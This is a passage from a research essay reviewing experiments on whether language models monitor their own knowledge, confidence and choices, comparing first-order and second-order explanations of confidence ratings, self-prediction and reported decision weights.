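If a model distinguishes the two painters and an outsider cannot, the model must be using information the outsider lacks. The obvious candidate is the strength of the stored date, as memory strength was for Hampton's monkeys. Reading the question triggers retrieval, so one year may come up strongly for the first painter while none does for the second. A model that answered "yes" whenever a year came up strongly would be right about both, and its rule would be about painters and years.

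Evidence from models' internal activations fits this account. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, a model's own activations had no advantage in the early layers. An advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through and then grew, which the researchers link to the retrieval of facts. They also cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who report that when a model goes wrong by retrieving a false association, its internal states look the same as when it is right. Such a signal would track whether the model has retrieved an answer but would not reveal that the answer is wrong. In a possible example from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' birth-year test, one of the highest-scoring wrong answers missed A. A. Milne's birth year by ten years.

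Refusals can work in the same way. Some of the models in that study replied "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer, mostly on the questions with the lowest scores, lower than those they tried and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues relate this to a finding by Ferrando and colleagues that certain directions in a model's activations reflect whether it has the relevant knowledge and influence whether it refuses. A model that refused whenever a name was unfamiliar would behave like this, so the state behind its "I don't know" could be about the name rather than about the model itself. In the fictional-events study, training also made the model better at refusing. When the researchers allowed Qwen2.5 3B to reply "I don't know", a format it had not trained on, its choice to answer or decline matched what it knew 78% of the time, up from 60%. This improvement is useful,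 and we would expect it if training had tied the choice more tightly to memory strength.

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) specifically to track the model's own success, but that training target alone cannot make it a representation of the model's own states. Some philosophers hold that an internal signal represents whatever it has the function of tracking. On that view, P(IK) represents something about the model, even if its raw material is memory strength. But it tracks how often the model's answers are marked right, which is a fact about behaviour. A predictor trained on model A's record has the same function whether it starts from A or from B, and for A the two did equally well. So on this view the predictor that starts from B would represent A's knowledge just as the one that starts from A does.

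The lack of any private advantage in mathematics may not favour memory strength over self-monitoring, since both could explain it. Memory strength fits the result because models differ in which facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a sum can mostly be judged from the problem itself. But a system that monitored itself might have no advantage there either, because before starting a long calculation it would have no mistakes to notice.

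## Language models that rate an answer they have given

The models in the last section judged whether they knew an answer before giving one. A model that has already answered can judge the answer itself. One very simple first-order explanation is that the model may read the question and answer as text and judge how well they fit, as it would with anyone's answer. In the same way, a teacher could mark an unsigned exam script that she had written as a student, using her knowledge of the subject and no insight into her state of mind when she wrote it.

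This rival explanation is hard to dismiss because a transformer's activations depend only on the text it has received so far. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, point out that a model therefore computes the same activations when it reads its own answer in a prompt as when it writes that answer. The activations must also be the same if someone else typed the answer, provided the rest of the text is identical, so writing an answer leaves no trace in the model beyond the words.

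A model's rating of its own answer can draw on information that an outsider lacks. When a model reads its answer that a minor painter was born in 1912, it computes afresh how strongly it associates that year with the painter, and an outsider can't see that association in the text. But the model would do the same if someone else had suggested 1912, so this kind of privileged access would not amount to monitoring how it reached its answer.

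### Hiding the answer, showing it, and changing its author

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters to a model that an answer is its own. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led this study and the three others by Kumaran and colleagues in this section. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, which chose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. A second prompt then gave it another model's answer and that model's accuracy, and let it change its own answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The second prompt showed the model its original answer in half of the conditions and "xx" in the other half.

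The model changed its answer on 13.1% of trials when it could see its original answer and on 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer on 39.2% of trials with the original visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence in it, measured from the token probabilities, by about 0.21. With no advice, the model's confidence almost exactly matched that of an ideal observer when the answer was hidden, and was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

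The researchers tested two simple explanations. One was that the model copied the visible answer without processing the question again. To test this, they gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed this false "original" 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The other explanation was that text in the prompt outweighed knowledge stored in the model. But the effect persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. There, the model changed its answer on 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

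The effect disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The model departed from that answer on 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

The model treated "its own" answer differently from answers attributed to others, so the strictest form of the simplest rival explanation is wrong. But anyone reading the prompt would know whose answer it was supposed to be, and a model could have learned from ordinary dialogue that speakers tend to stand by what they have said. A sharper test would use the hard latitude questions, show the model the option it had rejected, and label that option as its own answer. If its confidence in that option rose just as much, the label would explain the increase. The even-number task did include false labels, but there the model could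 detect the error from the question alone.

The advice had its own effect on confidence. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When the answer was hidden, the model's reactions to disagreement were on average 2.58 times as large as the ideal ones. In this example, a reaction of that size would take its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Its reactions to agreement were roughly the right size. GPT-4o also held on to visible answers and overreacted to disagreement.

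Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model uses an answer it can see as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. They take this idea from a theory of human confidence that also shows when it makes sense to rely on one's own answer.

### One sample or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare statistical models of confidence that they call first-order and second-order. They use these terms to distinguish the evidence that confidence is based on, not what a state represents, so a second-order model of confidence need not contain a second-order representation.

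Suppose a person judges whether dots are drifting left or right. On each trial, the person's brain receives a sample of the evidence, a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred at +1 if the dots are drifting right and at −1 if they are drifting left. The person answers "right" if the sample is above zero, and is correct 84% of the time.

In the first-order model, one sample fixes both the choice and the confidence in it. If the two directions are equally common, a sample x gives

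P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

A sample of 0.2 therefore leads to the answer "right" with a confidence of about 0.60, and a sample of −0.2 leads to "left" with the same confidence. Confidence in a two-way choice can never fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have changed the choice. Someone who worked like this could be unsure but could never judge that they had probably made a mistake.

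People do judge this, sometimes immediately after pressing the wrong button. In the second-order model they can, because confidence uses a sample that is partly separate from the choice sample. Take the case where the two samples are independent. The choice sample is 0.2, so the person answers "right", but the confidence sample is −1. The person's confidence then follows in two steps:

1. On its own, a sample of −1 puts the odds that the dots are drifting right at e^(−2), or about 0.135 to 1. That is a probability of 0.12.
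2. The person also knows that they answered "right". They give this answer 84.1% of the time when the dots drift right and 15.9% of the time when they drift left, so the answer multiplies the odds by about 5.3. The odds become 0.72 to 1, a probability of about 0.42.

The person now thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right. The calculation uses only the answer and how reliable such answers are, not the choice sample of 0.2.

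With these numbers, the person's confidence would fall below 0.5 after 57% of errors but only 3% of correct answers. Error detection gets worse as the samples become more alike and disappears when they are identical.

Fleming and Daw also describe a post-decisional model, in which more evidence arrives after the choice and confidence is based on all the evidence. If the new evidence is again −1, confidence in "right" falls to about 0.17.

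| Model | What confidence rests on | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The choice sample, 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Post-decisional | The choice sample, 0.2, and a later sample, −1 | 0.17 |
| Second-order | A separate sample, −1, and the fact that the answer was "right" | 0.42 |

Confidence below 0.5 therefore rules out only the single-sample model. In the post-decisional model, confidence can fall below 0.5 simply because the person keeps looking at the dots after choosing.

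The second-order model makes the distinctive prediction that giving an answer changes confidence. Before answering, people rate whichever option looks better, so their confidence is at least 0.5. Afterwards they must rate the answer they gave, which may by then look like the worse option. Ratings made after an answer should therefore be lower on average but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In published data from an anagram task, Fleming and Daw found the predicted improvement in separation, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which ratings became more informative when people had information about their own response, though confidence fell in only one of the experiments.

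The theory also shows why Gemma's behaviour was odd. An earlier answer is a useful clue to someone who has lost the evidence behind it. Gemma could use the same question and stored knowledge both times, so its earlier answer should have added very little information, and the extra 0.21 was overconfidence.

The second-order model may not need second-order representations. Fleming and Daw introduce it with two people, one who makes a choice and another who watches and rates it, and then propose that people rate themselves in the same way. They describe the computation as equivalent to inferring another actor's performance. Step 2 above would be the same if a colleague who is correct 84% of the time had said "right", and the teacher marking an unsigned script could follow it too. A system could do the calculation by explicitly estimating its own earlier choice sample, which would mean representing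 one of its own states, or by treating the answer as a report from a fairly reliable source. Fleming and Daw leave the mechanism open.

### What the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures

To measure how well people's ratings track their performance, researchers first need a measure of the performance itself. For the dots this is

d′ = z(share of "right" answers when the dots drift right) − z(share of "right" answers when they drift left)

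where z again converts a proportion into standard deviations. Here d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2, which is also the distance between the centres of the two curves.

Meta-d′, devised by Maniscalco and Lau, measures the quality of the ratings on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that a first-order observer would need for its ratings to separate its right answers from its wrong ones as well as the observed ratings do. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is called metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, defines sensitivity as the information available to metacognition and efficiency as the quality of the metacognitive processing itself. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings are as good as the evidence behind the choices allows. A ratio below 1 means that the ratings don't reflect some of that evidence, and a ratio above 1 means that they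 contain information beyond it.

The d′ in the fictional-events study described earlier is a different measure, type-2 d′, which rises with ability at the task. For example, a first-order observer that reports high confidence whenever the sample is more than 0.5 from zero has a type-2 d′ of about 0.56 if its d′ on the task is 1, and about 1.12 if its d′ on the task is 2. Its M-ratio is 1 in both cases.

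A high ratio shows that the ratings contain extra information, but not what that information is about. If the person in the example with independent samples sorts answers into "probably right" and "probably wrong", meta-d′ is about 3.8 and the ratio is about 1.9. The ratio could be just as high if a second person watched the same dots and rated the first person's answers, even though the second person would have no access to the first person's mind. Fleming and Daw report that they routinely see ratios above 1 in people, which they attribute to later or separate evidence.

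A language model's ratio might also exceed 1 if the model had to answer in a single token but could then reason at length before rating the answer, because it would work the problem out properly the second time. A low ratio wouldn't prove that a system lacks second-order representations either, since the system may represent its own states badly.

Published results on models are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite some studies that found reflective behaviour reminiscent of metacognition and others that found models' ratings still far from metacognitively effective. They also describe newer measures of how much information ratings carry about accuracy, which so depend less on the bell curves that meta-d′ assumes.

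*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports larger gains from training than the fictional-events result alone suggests. On trivia, the type-2 d′ of five small open models ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 afterwards. Accuracy also rose for most of the models, which could account for part of the gain. But Qwen2.5 1.5B's type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, so that model had become better at telling which answers it would get right.

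Qwen2.5 3B had the highest type-2 d′, 1.02, and answered 51% of questions correctly. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 with 85% accuracy. These scores don't show which model is more metacognitively efficient, because type-2 d′ does not adjust for ability and open trivia questions have no two-way d′ to divide by. The models judged their knowledge in a separate prompt that did not contain their answer, so they can't have been grading the answer's text. The remaining explanation is the strength of the stored fact, as with the models that predicted their success in advance.

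### What a stated rating draws on

Most uses of such ratings show the model its answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in its trivia answers on a verbal scale running up to "almost certain", and traced where the rating came from. The model might work out the rating only when asked, or it might evaluate the answer automatically as soon as it has read it and look up the result later. A token's activations cannot depend on later text, so any evaluation that appears immediately after the answer must have happened before the model reached the request for a rating.

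They found such an evaluation at the line break straight after the answer:

- Adding a "high confidence" pattern to the activations there raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 and appeared later, in layers 30 to 35, at the token where the model states its rating.
- Replacing the line break's activations with those from a question that the model had rated low also lowered the rating, although the question and answer on the page stayed the same.
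- Stopping the final token from reading the question and answer directly made no more difference than a control. With a shorter prompt, stopping it from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings.
- Interventions at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating.

The answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated the answer, as in a second-order model of confidence. They leave open whether this is introspection in any stronger sense.

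The evidence for separate processing is good, but the teacher also judges whether an answer fits its question, and that judgment is about the subject matter. For example, "Sydney is a poor answer to a question about Australia's capital" is a thought about Australia. The null result at the token before the answer counts against one kind of self-monitoring, because a model that used information about its own decision process should have been sensitive to changes there. A richer signal is also not always more accurate. The average probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

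In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) extended the work to errors by having models check their answers and then correct them. The ratings were far better than token probabilities at predicting which errors a model would detect. The activations at the line break improved that prediction, and they also predicted which errors the model could fix, which none of the behavioural measures could do. The researchers say that the ratings' advantage over token probabilities rules out a first-order account.

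This result rules out a model in which the token probabilities are the only sample. A first-order explanation, meaning one that uses only states about the world, can account for it. Suppose the model has answered "Sydney", and rereading the question strongly activates "Canberra". That one state, which is about Australia, would predict both that the model will reject its answer and that it can supply a better one. If no better answer is activated, the model may still rate "Sydney" a poor fit without being able to correct it.

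### Confidence signals that change behaviour

Much the same dispute began with rats. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right according to which was stronger. Mixtures close to half and half were hard to judge. The researchers recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while the rats waited to find out whether they had earned a reward.

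Many neurons fired as a model of confidence predicted. As the mixtures became easier, their firing changed in one direction after correct choices and in the opposite direction after errors. The same mixture could therefore produce different firing depending on whether the rat had chosen correctly, even before any feedback arrived, which a learned link between a smell and its usual outcome can't explain. In a version with delayed rewards, the rats were also willing to wait longer when the model predicted higher confidence.

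Fleming and Daw show that the crossing pattern appears even with a single sample, so the pattern in the rats' neurons need not mean that they detected the errors. In the dots example, if the curve is centred on 0.2 for a hard stimulus and 1 for an easy one, the sample's average distance from zero after correct answers grows from 0.88 to 1.29 as the stimulus gets easier. After errors it shrinks from 0.73 to 0.53, because an error on an easy stimulus means that noise has pushed the sample past zero, and noise seldom pushes it far past. Confidence rises with the distance from zero, so it follows the same crossing pattern. Kepecs and colleagues themselves stressed that simple operations could compute such a signal, and that it need not involve conscious awareness.

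Recordings show that a signal exists, but not that the animal uses it. Fleming and Daw cite a stronger experiment, in which researchers inactivated neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The monkeys declined more trials but judged the dots just as well as before.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for the same kind of evidence in their abstention study, where adding a pattern to Gemma's activations changed how often it declined questions. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because shifting probability from abstaining to answering is nearly the same thing as declining less often.

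GPT-4o was also told to abstain whenever it was less than T% confident, with T varied. It abstained more as T rose and less when its earlier confidence was higher, and the two effects were about the same size. The model seems to be comparing its confidence with a threshold, though oddly, because at 80% confidence it abstained half the time when T was only about 46. But response competition also predicts both effects. If a higher T in the prompt simply strengthens the tendency to abstain, and a stronger belief strengthens the tendency to answer, both will affect how often the model abstains without it comparing anything with T.

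Kumaran and colleagues base their argument for a second-order reading on ratings. In a separate prompt, they gave each of four models a question, its options and the answer the model had given, and asked it to rate that answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with confidence measured from token probabilities, and they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet both measures independently predicted abstention in all four models. Kumaran and colleagues reason that a model must evaluate its own output to rate it, and that abstention therefore draws on self-evaluation as well as on the strength of the evidence.

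The model is still evaluating a piece of text, though. The wording of the abstention prompt also suggests why ratings might predict abstention. It said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and included an instruction to abstain if no answer was clearly correct. Both tasks therefore required the model to judge whether an answer fitted the question. If a model had particular strengths and weaknesses in making this judgement, they would affect both tasks, and its ratings would predict its abstentions even where token probabilities did not.

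A causally active confidence signal isn't a mere by-product, and it supports the view that the model abstains because of something in its internal states. But its causal role doesn't settle what the signal is about, because strengthening or weakening a belief such as "the answer is probably 1912" would change abstention in the same way. In the monkeys, the intervention changed opting out but not the judgments themselves. That counts against explaining both with a single sample, but a separate estimate of the evidence or of the likely reward would explain the result just as well.

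Researchers could learn more from an intervention by combining it with the test of authorship. They could take the pattern that raises a model's ratings of its own answers and add it while the model rates identical answers attributed to someone else in the prompt. If both sets of ratings changed by the same amount, the pattern would most likely represent how well an answer fits its question, regardless of who gave it.

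## Language models that predict their own choices

Whether a model would give 1912 as a minor painter's birth year is a question about the model rather than the painter. Researchers have asked models questions like this, with some success. But a correct answer could still come from first-order states, because a model can find out what it would say by considering when the painter was born.

### Predicting an answer without writing it

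Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B to answer hypothetical questions about themselves. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should answer "u" when a separate prompt quotes that text and asks for the second character of the response it would give. Other questions asked whether the model would continue a sequence with an odd or an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

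Each model was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and then answered the same kinds of question about six other datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply to each type of question.

A model could improve in this way just by learning patterns from the examples, so Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same record. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, reached 31.8% after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so neither was simply the better predictor. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the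 gap. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

Two further results are harder to attribute to the training examples. One concerns how often a model gives each answer. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. After Llama was trained to predict itself, its average error in predicting such rates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for a model trained on another model's behaviour. The training examples included only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they contained no information about rates.

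The researchers also tested whether the model's predictions would follow a change in its behaviour. They fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also altered how it answered other prompts, but did not train it on any predictions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

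### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation as the mechanism. The model processes the quoted text much as it would if asked to continue it, so "Fuji" emerges as the likely continuation in its middle layers. Later layers extract the second letter.

This would explain both further results. The model's ordinary probabilities for "cat", "bear" and "bat" imply that "a" is the second letter 70% of the time. A simulation runs on the model's current weights, so its prediction changes when the model's behaviour does.

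Singh and colleagues argue that self-simulation meets the condition of privileged access but not that of second-order computation. An observer with only the prompt cannot tell that this model would say "Fuji", but the state that produces the answer is about a mountain, and the later step is about spelling. Philosophers describe a similar shortcut in people, who can find out whether they believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain.

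Although the question was about the model's own answer, the model could respond without representing "Fuji" as its own answer. After thousands of training examples, it could treat "Suppose you were asked the following" as an instruction to do the task and then report a detail of the result.

The failures also support the self-simulation explanation. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. A model that relied on simulation would have had to compose much of the review before it could predict the sentiment. A model with a description of its own tendencies could have predicted it without doing so, just as a person can know that she tends to write harsh reviews without composing one in her head.

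The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would give in to a hint or to a user who asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Both had learned to predict Llama's behavior better than guessing, which would have scored 50%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection to comparing models in this way. Models trained on different data differ in many respects, and those differences, rather than introspection, might explain why one predicts itself better. Comparing nearly identical models would be fairer. Song, Hu and Mahowald measured how well models without special fine-tuning predicted themselves and others, and found that similarity between models largely explained the advantage in self-prediction.

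Self-simulation predicts this pattern. If GPT-4o answers a question about Llama by working out its own completion, it will be right whenever the two models agree, and more similar models agree more often. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, interprets the evidence similarly. It attributes models' advantage over other models in predicting themselves to access to their own learned abstractions, and does not treat the results as showing that models are aware of their own processing.

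### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game requires a model to use a prediction about itself without stating it. The model receives a question it answered in the baseline test of the Delegate Game, but not its answer. The prompt reads, "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer," whether or not the answer was incorrect. A model that can work out what it answered before should avoid that option.

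Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the prompt said that the response "was lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score is

lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game has a lift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A model that always changed its answer in the game would have a lift of 1.

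A model could also raise its change rate without knowing what it had answered. Ackerman considered three such strategies: choosing at random, choosing an option that looks implausible, and adding noise to the decision. The table shows what each strategy predicts, with a dash where it makes no firm prediction.

| Strategy | Accuracy above chance on questions missed at baseline | Baseline second choice picked more often than chance | Entropy higher than at baseline |
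|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | No | – |
| Implausible choice | – | No | – |
| Added noise | – | – | Yes |
| Self-modelling | – | Yes | – |

Ackerman applied these tests to 12 models, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately. On the science questions (GPQA), four of them changed their answers more often than in the neutral version and behaved in a way that matched none of the rival strategies: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and the non-thinking mode of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The three OpenAI models also passed the tests on SimpleMC, the multiple-choice version of the factual questions.

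The entropy test may be too strict. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, for an entropy of about 0.24 bits. If it correctly rules out its first choice, the three remaining options are equally likely and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. Ackerman accepts that a rise in entropy does not contradict self-modelling, so some of the models that failed this test, such as Grok 3 and Qwen 3, may have been doing the same thing as those that passed.

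Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman points out that uncertainty about the earlier answer does not excuse this, because a model with no idea which of four options it had chosen could pick at random and still change its answer 75% of the time. All the models fell well below that rate. They also changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at baseline.

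The tests do not cover one simple first-order strategy. A model could take the message to mean that the obvious answer to the question is wrong, and move towards the next most plausible one. The belief behind this strategy is about the question, not about the model itself. The strategy would usually lead the model away from its earlier answer, because the option that looks most obvious to it now is probably the one it chose before. It would also lead the model to its second choice and give above-chance accuracy on questions the model had missed.

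This strategy could also explain the low change rates. Suppose the model treats the message as four times as likely if the obvious answer is wrong as if it is right. If the obvious answer has a probability of 0.5 and a rival has 0.3, their weights after the message would be 0.125 and 0.3, so the model would switch. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.06, the weights would be 0.225 and 0.06, so the model would keep its answer. It would therefore change its answer mostly when it had been unsure, as Ackerman found.

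Telling the model that someone else's unseen answer was wrong would help distinguish the accounts. If it moved away from its own first choice just as often, the word "your" would have no effect on how often it switched.

Grok 3's behavior complicates both accounts. When it delegated a short-answer question in the Delegate Game, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and on the factual questions this often matched its baseline answer. But in the Second Chance Game, it did not change its answers more often on the short-answer sets. Ackerman suggests that having information about one's likely answer and using it strategically may be separate abilities.

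### Reporting how much each factor counted

Self-simulation shows what a model would choose but not why. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report the reasons for their choices as numbers. They invented 100 agents, each with one type of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each decision involved five attributes, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The agent always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

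Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos are equal on the other attributes. Condo A is 0.5 of the way up the range for ceiling height and 0.9 of the way up the range for floor area, so it scores 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4. Condo B is at 0.4 and 0.2, so it scores 80 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.2 = 24. Macbeth chooses condo B, the smaller one with the lower ceilings, which few people would guess.

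The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent and never showed them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from its choices between new options, and these correlated with the intended weights at r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate prompts, they asked the models to imagine making a decision as each agent and to report only how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the models before fine-tuning correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what Macbeth would like cannot explain the result.

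Next, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation in people that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80. Training also improved reports about agents that had never appeared in the fine-tuning data, for whom the models relied on their existing preferences. For these agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

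Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature, but they think the reports could come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues themselves raise a similar possibility, that fine-tuning the models on choices taught them, as a side effect, to report the weights.

The choices are those of fictional characters, so the stored knowledge could be about them rather than about the model. A model could learn from Macbeth's choices that he likes high ceilings and small condos. That belief would guide the choices it makes for him, and the model could also express it in numbers when asked about the weights. The question is how heavily the model itself weighted each attribute, but a correct answer requires only a first-order belief about Macbeth. Training on self-reports might then teach a model to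 express such beliefs on a numerical scale, which would also help with new characters.

### Where the reported preferences are stored

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest reported the trained preferences accurately. In a tuned version of that model, the ability to report developed late. After 1,000 training steps, its estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its estimated weights at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained on reports.

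The accurate reports coincided with a change in where the model stored the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version of the model responded five or six layers earlier than the earlier version. They then tried to produce the same effect deliberately in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preferences. Restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers markedly improved its reports. They speculate that information stored in early layers is available to the parts of the model that put things into words.

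Atkinson and colleagues also examined whether the same weights drive both choosing and reporting. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair gave accurate reports. For each model, they estimated how much each trained component contributed to each task, then scored the similarity of the two sets of estimates, with a maximum score of 1. The score averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The ranges overlapped, so the score can't reliably classify a single model. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not come from whatever drives its choices.

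This makes it less likely that the accurate models store one set of facts for choosing and another for describing themselves. But we would also expect a shared source if a single belief, such as that Gregor Samsa dislikes noisy washing machines, were used for both tasks. The study therefore strengthens the case that the reports have the right cause, but does not undermine the first-order account of that cause.

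### What a third party could find out as cheaply

Whether a model has privileged access to its own states depends on which outside observer it has to outperform. Comşa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, on which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the description, whether or not an outside observer could do as well. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report by way of the reading, but he has not introspected.

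They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Only the amount of computation matters, so slow or expensive hardware makes no difference.

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks a model's next token. Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues gave four GPT and Gemini models the same task but asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models were no better at judging their own temperature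 than at judging another model's, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

In Binder and colleagues' experiment, a third party can run the model on the original prompt and read off the second character of its response. This takes no more computation than self-simulation and is always right, because the experiment defines the correct prediction by what the model does on that prompt. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly less than half the time. Song and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access, and it is if the third party may only study the model's past behaviour. But when they reject the temperature reports, they allow the third party to prompt the model, and by that standard self-simulation is not evidence of privileged self-access.

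The same observer would do well in the Second Chance Game, because asking the question again in plain form would usually reveal the earlier answer and would take about as much computation as playing the game once. Ackerman also reports no results for an outside competitor. A second model trying to avoid GPT-4o's earlier answers might succeed nearly as often as GPT-4o, since different models often favour the same option.

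For decision weights the comparison is closer. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer who can sample a model's choices can estimate the weights from them, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured the weights. In the follow-up, Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 decisions per character to get estimates that matched the intended weights at 0.92. They averaged 24 reports per character, and each report takes more computation than a decision, because the prompts are almost the same length but a report lists five attributes and numbers while a decision is a single letter. The observer therefore appears to need less computation. Accuracy is harder to compare, because the estimates from choices are also the standard for grading the reports.

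Oddly, if someone invented a way to read a model's internal states that took less computation, the model could stop introspecting by this criterion even though it hadn't changed. Song and colleagues say they want to capture what matters in practice, and a self-report is most useful when no method that takes less computation is as good. But a model could meet the criterion through a shortcut to the value of a single artificial neuron. Song and colleagues suggest excluding such low-level states. Even then, a model could meet the criterion without representing any of its states as its own.

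### Comparisons with outsiders in 2026

Later studies have given the outsider different kinds of information, and their results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used Binder's design to test whether models could predict how they would respond to altered prompts. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. The outsider predicted each model's responses as well as the model itself did.

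*Strangers to Themselves* gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. The models did no better with their own record than with another model's, which suggests that all the useful information came from the records.

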